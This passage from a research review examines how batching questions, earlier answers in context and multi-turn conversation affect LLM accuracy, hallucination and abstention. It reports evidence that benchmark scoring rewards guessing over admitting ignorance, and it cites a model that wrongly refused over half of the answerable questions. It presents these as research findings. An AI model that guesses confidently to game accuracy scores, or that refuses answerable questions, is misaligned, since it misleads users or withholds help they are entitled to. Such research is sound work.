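Without worked examples, the average loss of accuracy was still small. Wang and colleagues gave seven models six classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive, with up to 100 items in a prompt. Accuracy averaged 75.5% for single items and 72.3% for batches. The models mostly made the same kinds of mistake in both formats. The distribution of errors across labels differed significantly in only 9 of 180 comparisons, the number expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Errors did not clearly cluster at the start or end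 of a batch.

Mixing different kinds of reasoning problem lowered scores more. Wang and colleagues put two to ten problems from different benchmarks in one prompt and compared the results with the models' scores on single problems. The batched score was lower in 82% of comparisons, by an average of 13.5 points, and higher in the rest, by an average of 2.9 points. The average loss across all comparisons was about 10.5 points. The two models in this experiment, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B, could often handle a batch from a single benchmark as well as single problems, so the number of questions can't be the whole explanation.

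A study of customer-service calls went up to 50 questions per prompt. Zhu, Zong and Rossouw (2025), in *How Accurate Are LLMs at Multi-Question Answering on Conversational Transcripts?*, asked yes/no questions such as whether an agent had verified the customer's account information. The model also had to give the number of the line in the transcript that best supported each answer. Human annotators checked GPT-4o's replies on 50 transcripts:

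| Questions in the prompt | Correct yes/no answers | Correct supporting lines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 91% |
| 20 | 91% | 86% |
| 30 | 88% | 85% |
| 40 | 84% | 81% |
| 50 | 84% | 75% |

The supporting lines test hallucination more directly than the yes/no answers, because a model that gives a wrong line can be backing its claim with false evidence. The accuracy of the supporting lines fell by 15 points. But Zhu and colleagues did not include a condition with one question per prompt, so the table only compares small batches with large ones. They report a decline in all models as the number of questions grew, yet GPT-4o-mini's yes/no score was 78% with ten questions and 79% with fifty. Every model except GPT-4o was scored by how often it agreed with GPT-4o's answers in batches of ten, and some of those answers were wrong.

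Xu, Zhao and Xie (2026), in *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, raised the number of questions per prompt from 1 to 64. They wanted to send each question to the cheapest adequate model while also choosing how many questions to combine. With three Qwen3 models, accuracy stayed nearly level up to about 16 questions on a news classification task and about 8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Beyond those sizes, accuracy fell sharply, especially for the smallest model. The largest batches sometimes produced repetitive or malformed output.

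Results from batches of five questions are weak evidence about batches of fifty. Accuracy may fall steeply at some batch size that depends on the model and the task. If so, a tester who tries only one size may find no format effect for one model and a large one for another.

### Hard problems and reasoning effort

The largest losses in text appear on difficult problems. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on seven benchmarks, mostly mathematics, first with one question per prompt and then with several. It rotated the questions so that each appeared once in every position. With five questions per prompt, the first prompt contains questions 1 to 5, the next contains questions 2 to 6, and so on, wrapping round at the end. A hard question that happened to come last in the benchmark therefore can't create a false position effect. However, the rotation always places each question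 alongside the same neighbours.

The results for DeepSeek-R1, then one of the strongest reasoning models, show how much question difficulty matters. The batched scores are averages over four batch sizes.

| Benchmark | Batch sizes | One at a time | In batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3 to 12 | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| MATH500, harder mathematics | 3 to 9 | 97.0% | 92.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 2 to 5 | 70.2% | 64.6% |
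| LiveCodeBench, programming | 2 to 5 | 63.4% | 40.8% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 2 to 5 | 81.7% | 52.5% |

The number of questions alone does not easily explain why twelve easy problems did less harm than five hard ones. The GSM8K result also differs from that of Xu and colleagues, who found a sharp fall on the same benchmark with their models' thinking mode switched off. Written reasoning may therefore protect a model from interference when the problems are easy, although the two studies used different models.

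Pan and colleagues found that, on AIME 2024, models that did well on batches of problems wrote less about the first problem when others followed. Weaker models, such as a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, used much of their reasoning on the first problem. Accuracy was generally higher for problems earlier in the prompt, and putting easy problems first gave better results than putting hard ones first.

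Raising the reply limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made almost no difference, so running out of space was not the main cause. The best evidence for a problem with effort comes from models trained to reason briefly. One of these, Efficient-R1-7B, scored 88.2% on single MATH500 problems, below the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's 93.0%. In batches of nine, however, it scored 66.0%, well above the DeepSeek model's 49.4%.

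Putting several questions in one prompt can also separate models that score almost equally on single questions. AReaL-boba-RL-7B scored 95.0% on single MATH500 problems and 60.8% on batches, while OpenThinker2-7B scored 93.8% and 83.3%. Pan and colleagues regard this separation as a strength of their test. The test does measure a real ability, but that ability includes managing a long task as well as solving the problems in it.

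### When a shared prompt helps

One question can also provide useful context for another. In *SCBO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how people had answered social surveys, given each person's demographic profile and some of their other answers. The researchers grouped related questions into batches and put the ones they expected to be easier first. Across four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, batching raised accuracy in 46 of 48 combinations of model, survey and amount of supplied information.

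Answers to related survey questions help predict one another. For example, a person's view of the importance of religion helps predict their view of same-sex marriage, so a correct early prediction can improve a later one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on the World Values Survey peaked at around 8 to 16 questions per prompt, then levelled off or fell slightly, but it was higher at every batch size tested than with single questions.

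But the batched prompts also contained more evidence. If each question came with one of the person's known answers, a single-question prompt contained one known answer, while a batch of ten contained ten, all available for every question. Li and colleagues did not test single questions with the whole shared set, so their comparison can't separate the benefit of batching from the benefit of extra information. Batching helped less when each question came with more known answers, which suggests that the extra information mattered. Averaged over models and surveys, the relative improvement was 6.5% with one known answer per question, 5.7% with two and 4.9% with three.

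The results also depended on which questions were grouped together. Random grouping reduced accuracy more than any other change Li and colleagues made to their method. Cheng and colleagues had found no overall benefit from grouping similar questions, and on one language task it lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 70.4%. Their questions were separate problems, while the survey questions were all about the same person. Questions about ten unrelated birthdays are more like the separate problems.

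Wang and colleagues found that sharing a prompt also made answers more consistent. They gave models a numbered list of texts and asked which ones belonged under each label. Accuracy was 20 points higher when they asked about all the labels in one prompt than when they used a separate prompt for each label. With separate prompts, the models more often put one text under two labels or under none. In a shared prompt, the models could take account of the lists they had already written.

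### What a lost point can mean

Most of these studies measure accuracy, which falls whether a model makes a reasoning error, skips a question, gives an unreadable reply or invents something. In the analysis by Pan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's main failures on AIME 2024 were reasoning errors and skipped questions. It often concentrated on the first problem even though the prompt told it to answer them all. The smaller Light-R1-7B was more likely to repeat the same text endlessly or reach the length limit. Skipped questions and cut-off replies lower accuracy without the model stating anything false.

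Models can score lower on prompts with several questions because they omit answers or format them badly, which has little to do with the questions themselves. Wang and colleagues found that a small early version of GPT-3 scored 63% on single items but zero in batches of five, because it produced almost no answers. Zhu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 on transcripts with up to ten questions each. When the number of questions in the prompt rose from 40 to 50, the model's agreement with GPT-4o fell from 87% to 79%, and the share of replies with formatting errors rose from zero to 12%. Those errors may account for much of the drop.

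Putting several questions in one prompt can lower both accuracy and the number of invented answers. Suppose a model knows five of ten dates and invents the other five when asked one at a time. In a batch, it answers only the first six questions, of which it knows three, and skips the rest. Its correct and invented answers each fall from five to three, so batching appears to make the model worse if we measure only accuracy, but better if we count hallucinations.

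None of these text studies tested a model on the same absent-fact questions both one at a time and in a batch. Several also required the model to choose from fixed labels, with no option to abstain. The studies show that batching can reduce accuracy, sometimes severely, but not how often it leads a model to invent an answer when it would otherwise have abstained.

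## How earlier answers affect later ones

In both batched and sequential runs, the model's earlier answers stay in its context and can influence later ones. This influence probably caused some of the errors that Chen and colleagues found when LLaVA-13B named five objects at once, since correcting its earlier answers raised its score.

If a model invents 3 March 1742 as the birthday of an obscure bishop, the date becomes part of the text from which it predicts every later token. Later passages agree with earlier ones in most of the documents the model learned from, so it becomes more likely to write text that fits the date and less likely to contradict it.

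How an invented answer affects the next one depends on the next question. If the tester asks how old the bishop was in 1770, the model may repeat the error by calculating from the invented date. If the tester asks for a source, the model may defend the date with an invented parish register. If the tester asks about someone else, the bishop's date is irrelevant, but the model may still make a new error because it has answered every earlier question with an exact date. In a test of ten unrelated birthdays, only this last effect can raise the error count. The model can repeat or defend an error only when it is asked another question about the same fact, as often happens in conversations.

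It is hard to detect carry-over by checking whether errors occur together. Suppose earlier answers have no influence on later ones, and half of all runs cover an easy topic, on which the model gets 10% of answers wrong, while the other half cover a hard one, on which it gets 50% wrong. The model will still get the second question wrong 43% of the time after a wrong first answer, and only 24% of the time after a right one, because runs with a wrong first answer are more likely to be on the hard topic.

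### Defending a wrong answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied how models justify their wrong answers. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models began more than 95% of their replies with "yes" or "no", before showing any working. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model cannot solve such problems in the single step it takes to write one word, so it often gives a wrong answer and then writes an explanation to match.

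GPT-4, for example, said that 9,677 is not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745. In fact, 9,677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no. They call an error like this a snowballed hallucination: a false claim that the model makes to support an earlier mistake, but can recognise as false in a new session.

Averaged over the three tasks, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. ChatGPT's rate ranged from 37% for false factorisations to 97% for errors in flight routes. Many of the invented explanations were therefore not due to missing knowledge, at least in the sense that the model could reject them when it had not already given an answer that they supported.

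This does not show how many of the errors the opening word caused. Checking whether 13 divides a number is easier than deciding whether the number is prime, so a model could do better on the separate check even if the opening word had no effect. A more direct test would change the opening word from "no" to "yes" and count the false claims that follow. The overall error rates, 60% for ChatGPT and 83% for GPT-4, are also specific to these questions. Every number in the prime set was prime, so a model that tends to answer "no" would get nearly all of them wrong.

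Asking the models to think step by step let them work on the problem before committing to an answer and reduced the error rates to 9% and 4%. A mistake in their reasoning could still cause others. In one flight problem, ChatGPT counted three flights out of a city that had only two, then listed a third that didn't exist. Making the models' word choices more random had little effect on the error rates.

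These results are now mainly of historical interest because many recent models reason before answering by default, but the proposed mechanism is more general. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to association, with repeated wrong answers in the context strengthening the link to the false output.

### Checking facts without the first draft

If an earlier answer distorts later ones, removing it from the context should help. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tested this with Meta's open model Llama 65B in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model wrote a draft, generated questions to check the facts in it, answered these questions and revised the draft. Variants of the method differed in what the model had in its context while it answered the questions.

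In the *joint* variant, the model wrote the checking questions and their answers in one response, with the draft still in its context. In the *two-step* variant, it answered all the questions together in a new prompt that left out the draft. In the *factored* variant, it answered each question in a separate prompt. The factored variant is a single-probe design, and the other two are batched.

The table shows results on three of the four tasks. For the two list tasks, the score is the share of names in the final list that are correct. The easier lists were of people with a given profession and birthplace, such as politicians born in Boston, and the harder ones came from Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. For biographies, the score is based on the share of claims that an automatic fact-checker could support.

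| Method | Easier lists | Harder lists | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | Not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |

Removing the draft raised the score by six or seven points on both list tasks. Separating the checking questions from one another then lowered one score by four points and raised the other by one. In this experiment, the model's earlier claims about the same facts seem to have lowered the scores more than the other questions did.

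However, the easier task had only 56 questions, and the revised lists averaged little more than one name, so each percentage is based on only 60 to 80 names. A seven-point difference could easily be chance. The factored variant's better results on all four tasks are more persuasive. On one of those tasks, a set of factual questions, it scored 0.48 on a combined measure of precision and completeness, compared with 0.46 for the joint variant.

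Checking also made the model drop some correct answers. On the easier lists, the two-step variant cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 and the number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. On the biographies, the largest gain in score, from 63.7 to 71.4, came from an extra step in which the model compared each separate answer with the draft. Keeping the draft out of the context while answering therefore explains only part of the method's improvement.

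Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that only about 17% of the names in the easier lists were correct, but when checking individual names, the model answered about 70% of the questions correctly. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but gave her birthplace as Chicago when asked about her alone.

That 53-point gap doesn't measure carry-over, because the two tasks differ. A model has to search its knowledge by birthplace to list politicians born in Boston, but it can check one of them by starting from the name and recalling the birthplace, which is probably easier. A fairer comparison would be to ask the model the same birthplace question with and without the list in its context.

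### Errors that lead to new errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of earlier errors by writing the model's earlier answers themselves. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

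Most of the models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best performer in the main comparison, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant error rate of 4.5% per turn would give the same result, so this alone doesn't show that earlier answers affected later ones. Sinha and colleagues therefore also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure also fell as the task went on.

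Accuracy could fall because the conversation grows longer or because it contains errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which suggests that length matters. As they raised the share of errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. The number of turns and the format had not changed, so the additional loss must have come from the wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*.

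Larger models coped better with long histories, but not with errors in them. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as the number of errors in it grew. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is related to the useful ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. A model that is good at continuing patterns may also keep making mistakes when its earlier answers contain them.

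Qwen3 models with thinking mode on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded them for completing tasks rather than for predicting likely text. Another is that their earlier reasoning did not stay in the context, so they worked on each turn afresh. Their written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers.

Keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped Gemma3 12B, which has no thinking mode, stay accurate for longer. A single-probe design removes the whole history. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals was less reliable. It helped the Gemma models in early turns, but the rechecking filled their context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

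The experiment measured arithmetic errors rather than invented facts, and the models had no option to abstain. Each answer built on the one before, unlike answers to questions about ten unrelated birthdays. The size of the effect may also depend on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models kept an accurate count when they only had to add one each time, under conditions where they had failed to keep a running total.

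Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more realistic tasks by reading descriptions of failed attempts by AI agents. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on a set of household tasks in a text-based world. These figures are much weaker evidence, since an agent may repeat a failed action only because it can't find a better one.

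### Follow-up questions

Fan and colleagues suspect that self-conditioning also occurs in conversation. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Each question begins a three-turn conversation. Hallucination rates tended to rise over the three turns in the legal, research and medical conversations but fall in the programming ones.

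As evidence of carry-over, Fan and colleagues counted how many of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later. Their counts are for the research questions.

| Model | Incorrect references in first reply | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 (5.4%) |
| GPT-5, thinking | 223 | 21 (9.4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20.5%) |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 152 | 19 (12.5%) |
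| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (3.9%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 (6.3%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 (3.7%) |

Overall, the models repeated 137 of 1,860 incorrect references, or about 7%. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how often they repeated correct ones, since a follow-up question on the same subject is a good reason to cite the same paper. The count also leaves out any new false claims that the models made to defend an earlier one, or because the conversation already contained errors. Thinking had no consistent effect on repetition, although it had a clear effect on Sinha and colleagues' addition task. With thinking, GPT-5 repeated a larger share of its incorrect references and GPT-5.2 a smaller share, but either difference could be due to chance.

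The HalluHard project's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, attributes the higher rates in later turns to models conditioning on their own mistakes. But the questions also change in later turns. For the legal cases, the model that writes the follow-ups is instructed to be specific, so a conversation that starts with a general rule of evidence may move on to particular precedents, which are harder to recall. Programming conversations often become easier as they narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function, which is how Fan and colleagues explain the falling rates in programming.

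The follow-ups also differ between models, because they depend on what each model has said. If a model has invented a court case, the next question may ask for details of it, and the only good answer is to admit that the case doesn't exist. A tester could separate the effect of a question's place in the conversation from that of the question itself by rewriting each third-turn question to make sense alone and asking it in a new conversation.

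The published scores average all three turns, so they don't measure carry-over either. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest rate, 30.2%, followed by GPT-5.2 with thinking and web search at 38.2%. Without web search, their rates were 60.0% and 53.8%, respectively. All the models date from 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

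*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, kept the task fixed and varied how the instructions were delivered. It split instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing a database query or solving a school mathematics problem, into several pieces and tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When the pieces arrived one message at a time, the models performed 39% worse on average than when they had the whole instruction from the start. When all the pieces arrived together in one list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

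The models often offered a solution before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on those early attempts. In one variation, a final message said that the earlier solutions were wrong, repeated all the pieces and asked for another try. Scores improved but remained below those for the single list. In both cases the model had the complete instruction in one message, so the rest of the conversation must have caused the remaining loss, whether through the wrong attempts, the extra length or the statement that the attempts were wrong.

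Results also varied more between conversations when the instructions arrived in pieces. Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times, and the gap between good attempts (the 90th percentile) and poor ones (the 10th) more than doubled, while the scores of the good attempts fell by only 16%. An early wrong assumption can spoil an entire conversation, while another with the same instruction goes well. In a test with several probes per run, this would cause errors to cluster within particular runs.

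The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models. This is compatible with the result for thinking models on the addition task, because every turn of that task contained all the information the model needed. Laban and colleagues found that reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average, and that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

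The study measured success at tasks rather than invented facts, and its setup is likely to make carry-over severe. Laban and colleagues expect the largest losses when each new message changes the whole solution. A list of unrelated birthdays is the opposite case, because the right answer to each question doesn't depend on the others.

### When longer conversations help

A long conversation history does not always increase errors. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) tested three small models on 999 questions from BoolQ, a public set of yes/no questions. The models could also answer "I don't know". Each question appeared alone or as the last turn of a conversation with 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. Keeping the final question the same avoids the main problem with comparing turns in HalluHard.

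The earlier turns came in four versions. One contained only procedural exchanges, with nothing about the subject of the question. Another discussed related topics, and a third used made-up terms. The misleading version used made-up terms and was also written to push the model towards the wrong answer.

As conversations grew longer, Phi-4-mini gave more correct answers relative to wrong ones in all four versions. It also said "I don't know" more often relative to wrong answers, so its share of wrong answers fell. DeepSeek-7B's ratio of correct to wrong answers improved in every version except the misleading one, where there was no clear change. Qwen2.5-7B, the most accurate of the three on single questions, benefited from long procedural conversations, but it became less accurate and abstained less often as misleading conversations grew longer.

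Some of the improvement may have little to do with knowledge. When DeepSeek-7B received each question alone, it was right 14% of the time and wrong 44% of the time, much worse than if it had tossed a coin for the questions it answered. It may have had trouble with the instructions or the answer format, and a longer conversation may have helped with that.

These results are compatible with self-conditioning, because Neergaard and colleagues varied the length and subject of the conversation but did not test the effect of a model's own errors. The earlier turns were not test questions, so the models had no series of wrong answers to continue. Even in the misleading version, the pressure came from the user. The results do give good reason to doubt that length by itself increases false answers in these three models.

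In a smaller study, *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar collected 608 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to prompts meant to provoke confabulation, some with a conversation history and some without. Three cognitive science students labelled the responses, and 359 (59%) counted as confabulations. The share was lower when the model had a conversation history, especially for questions with a false assumption and questions about things the model didn't know.

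This is closer to a measure of invention than most of the other evidence, and it suggests that a shared context doesn't always do harm. But Česnik and colleagues tested only one small model, and they describe the difference without giving a rate for each condition or explaining what the histories contained. A history that supplies a missing fact or exposes a false assumption could easily prevent a confabulation, while one full of invented answers might encourage it. The labels were also somewhat uncertain. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their reliability was 0.61 for a single student and 0.82 for all three students combined.

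### How to isolate carry-over

To measure carry-over directly, a tester would keep all the questions fixed and change only the earlier answers. In a sequential test, for example, the same nine questions would always come before the same tenth one. The tester would write the first nine replies and compare the model's answers to the tenth question:

| Comparison | Effect it measures |
|---|---|
| No earlier questions, or nine questions with a blank reply such as "Noted" | Extra questions and a longer context |
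| Blank replies or correct answers | Having earlier answers in the context |
| Correct answers or wrong answers | Errors in those answers |

Sinha and colleagues compared correct and wrong answers in this way for arithmetic. For factual questions, if all ten people are obscure, the model cannot distinguish their real birthdays from invented ones, so correct and wrong histories should have the same effect. A better test would start with nine people whose birthdays the model can reliably give, such as Albert Einstein and Charles Darwin, and end with an obscure person. If the model then invents a date more often after nine wrong answers than after nine correct ones, the errors themselves must have caused the increase.

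The wrong answers would need to be realistic, because a model may treat a plausible date differently from an absurd one. Replies written by the tester may not resemble the model's own, so the tester could instead use wrong answers from the model's earlier runs. To check whether it matters that the wrong dates appear to be the model's own, the tester could also put the same dates in the user's messages.

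The tester would need about 430 runs in each condition, each ending with a question about a different obscure person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the invention rate from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same people in both conditions could reduce that number, because the model may invent dates more readily for some people than for others, and those differences would largely cancel out.

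## When the model can decline to answer

Asking questions in a batch could lead a model to invent answers where it would otherwise have admitted that it didn't know. Suppose the ten birthday questions form a numbered list with a blank after each name. A reply with "unknown" on line 4 looks unfinished beside nine dates, and the dates the model has already put on lines 1 to 3 serve as examples of what belongs on line 4. If the model receives the fourth question alone, it has no other lines to match, and "I don't know" is an ordinary reply.

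The idea that asking questions in a list changes how often a model declines to answer is still a hypothesis. Researchers have tested how scoring rules, instructions, answer options and examples affect abstention, but mostly with one question per prompt. They have not yet compared abstention on the same unanswerable questions asked alone and in a list, which is needed to test the hypothesis.

A model that is allowed to decline may still guess, even when it is asked only one question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and told to give the day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

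### Why models guess

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of that paper, traces hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text, and facts without a pattern are hard to learn from a single mention. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but the tests that developers use to compare models do little to reward abstaining.

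Most popular benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and abstaining has none, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold that the tester chooses. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being correct can expect to score

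$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. For $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, but its own formula gives 3.) At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. At 60%, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. A random guess at a birthday would lose almost 3 points on average.

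Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt so that a model can adjust to it. They compared two OpenAI models on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, first without mentioning scoring and then telling the models to make their best guess because only correct answers would count.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
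| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The instruction led GPT-5-mini to answer about 62 more of every 100 questions, adding 6 correct answers and 56 wrong ones. Its wrong answers almost quadrupled, although its knowledge had not changed. The instruction had little effect on o4-mini, which already answered nearly everything. If a list of blanks works like a mild instruction to guess, it should increase wrong answers from models that normally abstain and have little effect on models that usually guess.

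The opposite instruction is less effective. Kalai and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at the two higher thresholds, all four had negative average scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

A separate experiment shows how a test that reports only accuracy can penalize a more careful model. GPT-5 answered each question twice, independently, and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but the published scores imply that the share of questions it answered wrongly fell from 44% to 14%.

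These experiments show that models respond to a stated scoring rule, but not how much of the guessing comes from past scoring. The incentive by itself also doesn't imply a format effect, because if a tester scores ten birthdays as ten separate questions, the threshold for each is the same in a list as it is alone. The incentive could matter more in a list if numbered questions resemble an exam more than a single question from a user does, but this is speculation.

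### Permission to abstain

Testers often explicitly allow models to abstain, which had a large effect in the audit by Kim and colleagues. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that an instruction to abstain was enough to eliminate hallucinations by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in a 50-question test, although the models also declined 10% of the answerable questions. GPT-3.5-turbo still hallucinated on 6%. Zero hallucinations in 50 questions is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.

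*AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of unanswerable questions, used a longer instruction that described several situations in which a model should abstain. One line told the model to choose from any answer options only if it had enough information. The instruction raised abstention without significantly reducing the share of answerable questions that the models answered. It covered many situations at once, so the result doesn't show how much the line about options contributed.

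Telling the model it can decline to answer can make a single-question test hard to compare with a list. If the tester writes "say so if you don't know" above each single question but only once above a list of fifty, the last question in the list is much further from the instruction. The tester could make the comparison fairer by repeating the instruction beside each question in the list.

A model may also have a low hallucination rate because it refuses too many questions. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a HalluLens benchmark result in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it attempted, but wrongly refused 56.77% of the answerable questions. A tester who asked only unanswerable questions would not discover these mistaken refusals.

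### A slot for "unknown"

Including a non-answer among the answer options can also increase abstention. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 true-or-false logic problems, all with definite answers. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

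The wording of the option hardly mattered, since the models chose an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" almost as often as "Unknown", and one model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. But adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions had little effect. This suggests that models could abstain more often on a numbered list with an "unknown" box on every line than on a single open question, and less often on a list with room only for dates.

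Some of these abstentions were unnecessary, but many seem to reflect real difficulty. Ling and colleagues argue that much of the abstention does not reflect real uncertainty. When they removed the extra option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right. But random guessing would get 50%, so a model that guessed whenever it didn't know the answer would need to know only about a third of the answers to score 66%. The models' written reasoning also supported the correct answer only slightly more often than the wrong one (40.6% versus 37.4% of these abstentions, as judged by an automatic classifier).

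Ling and colleagues also looked for the source of the abstention inside a smaller model, Olmo-3-7B. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the *logit lens* technique converts the numbers at an intermediate layer into the answer they would produce if processing stopped there. They used it to compare all 33 layers with and without the "Unknown" option, and concluded that the middle layers still carry the correct answer but later layers override it.

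This evidence comes from logic problems whose prompts contain all the necessary information. When asked for an obscure birthday, the model has to recognize that it doesn't know the date. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites earlier work showing that a model's internal activations help predict whether its answers are accurate. A tester could measure such a signal for the same unfamiliar name alone and as the fourth item in a list. If the signal stayed the same but the reply changed from "I don't know" to a date, the list would have affected the choice to answer rather than the recognition of the name. If the signal changed too, the other names would have interfered with recognition before the model chose whether to answer.

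### Earlier answers as examples

The second part of the hypothesis is that each answer in a list serves as an example for the next. Models can learn a task from a few worked examples in a prompt, and Feng, Hong and Zhang (2024), in *Auto-Demo Prompting*, tried to make a batch supply its own examples. In an ordinary batch, the model reads all the questions and then writes only the answers. In Auto-Demo Prompting, it repeats each question before answering it. By the tenth question, its reply contains nine questions, each followed by its answer.

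Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on five datasets of mathematics and language questions, mostly in batches of 8 to 32. Repeating the questions gave higher accuracy than ordinary batching in most experiments. In some cases it was also slightly more accurate than asking single questions. On the mathematics set GSM8K, for example, GPT-4o scored 95.7% in batches of 16 and 95.3% with single questions, a difference that could easily be chance.

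Earlier question-answer pairs may serve as examples, which would explain the improvement over ordinary batches. A simpler explanation is that repeating a question places it directly before its answer, so the model no longer has to match an answer to a question far back in the prompt. However, Feng and colleagues found that grouping similar questions together raised accuracy on both datasets where they tried it. This supports the first explanation, because similar examples usually help a model more than unrelated ones.

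Feng and colleagues also cite earlier research in which wrong labels in the examples usually lowered accuracy by at most 5%. Examples can apparently teach a model the form of an answer even when their content is wrong. In a list of birthdays, an invented date on line 1 could set the pattern "name, then date" as effectively as a correct one. The repeated labels on ROPE's AAAAB pictures may be an extreme case of this.

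The Auto-Demo experiments can't show whether this pattern suppresses abstention. Their prompts required a label or number for every item, with no option to decline, so the experiments could measure only accuracy.

A study of questions about dates comes closer. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, gave models a passage and a question tied to a particular time, such as which title a chess player received in 2009. Some of the questions had no answer. In one experiment with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, they compared four prompts. All four told the model to write "No Answer" if there was no correct answer, but they differed in the examples that came before the question:

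| Examples in the prompt | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|
| None | Baseline |
| One question with the reply "No Answer" | Mostly more abstention, both correct and mistaken |
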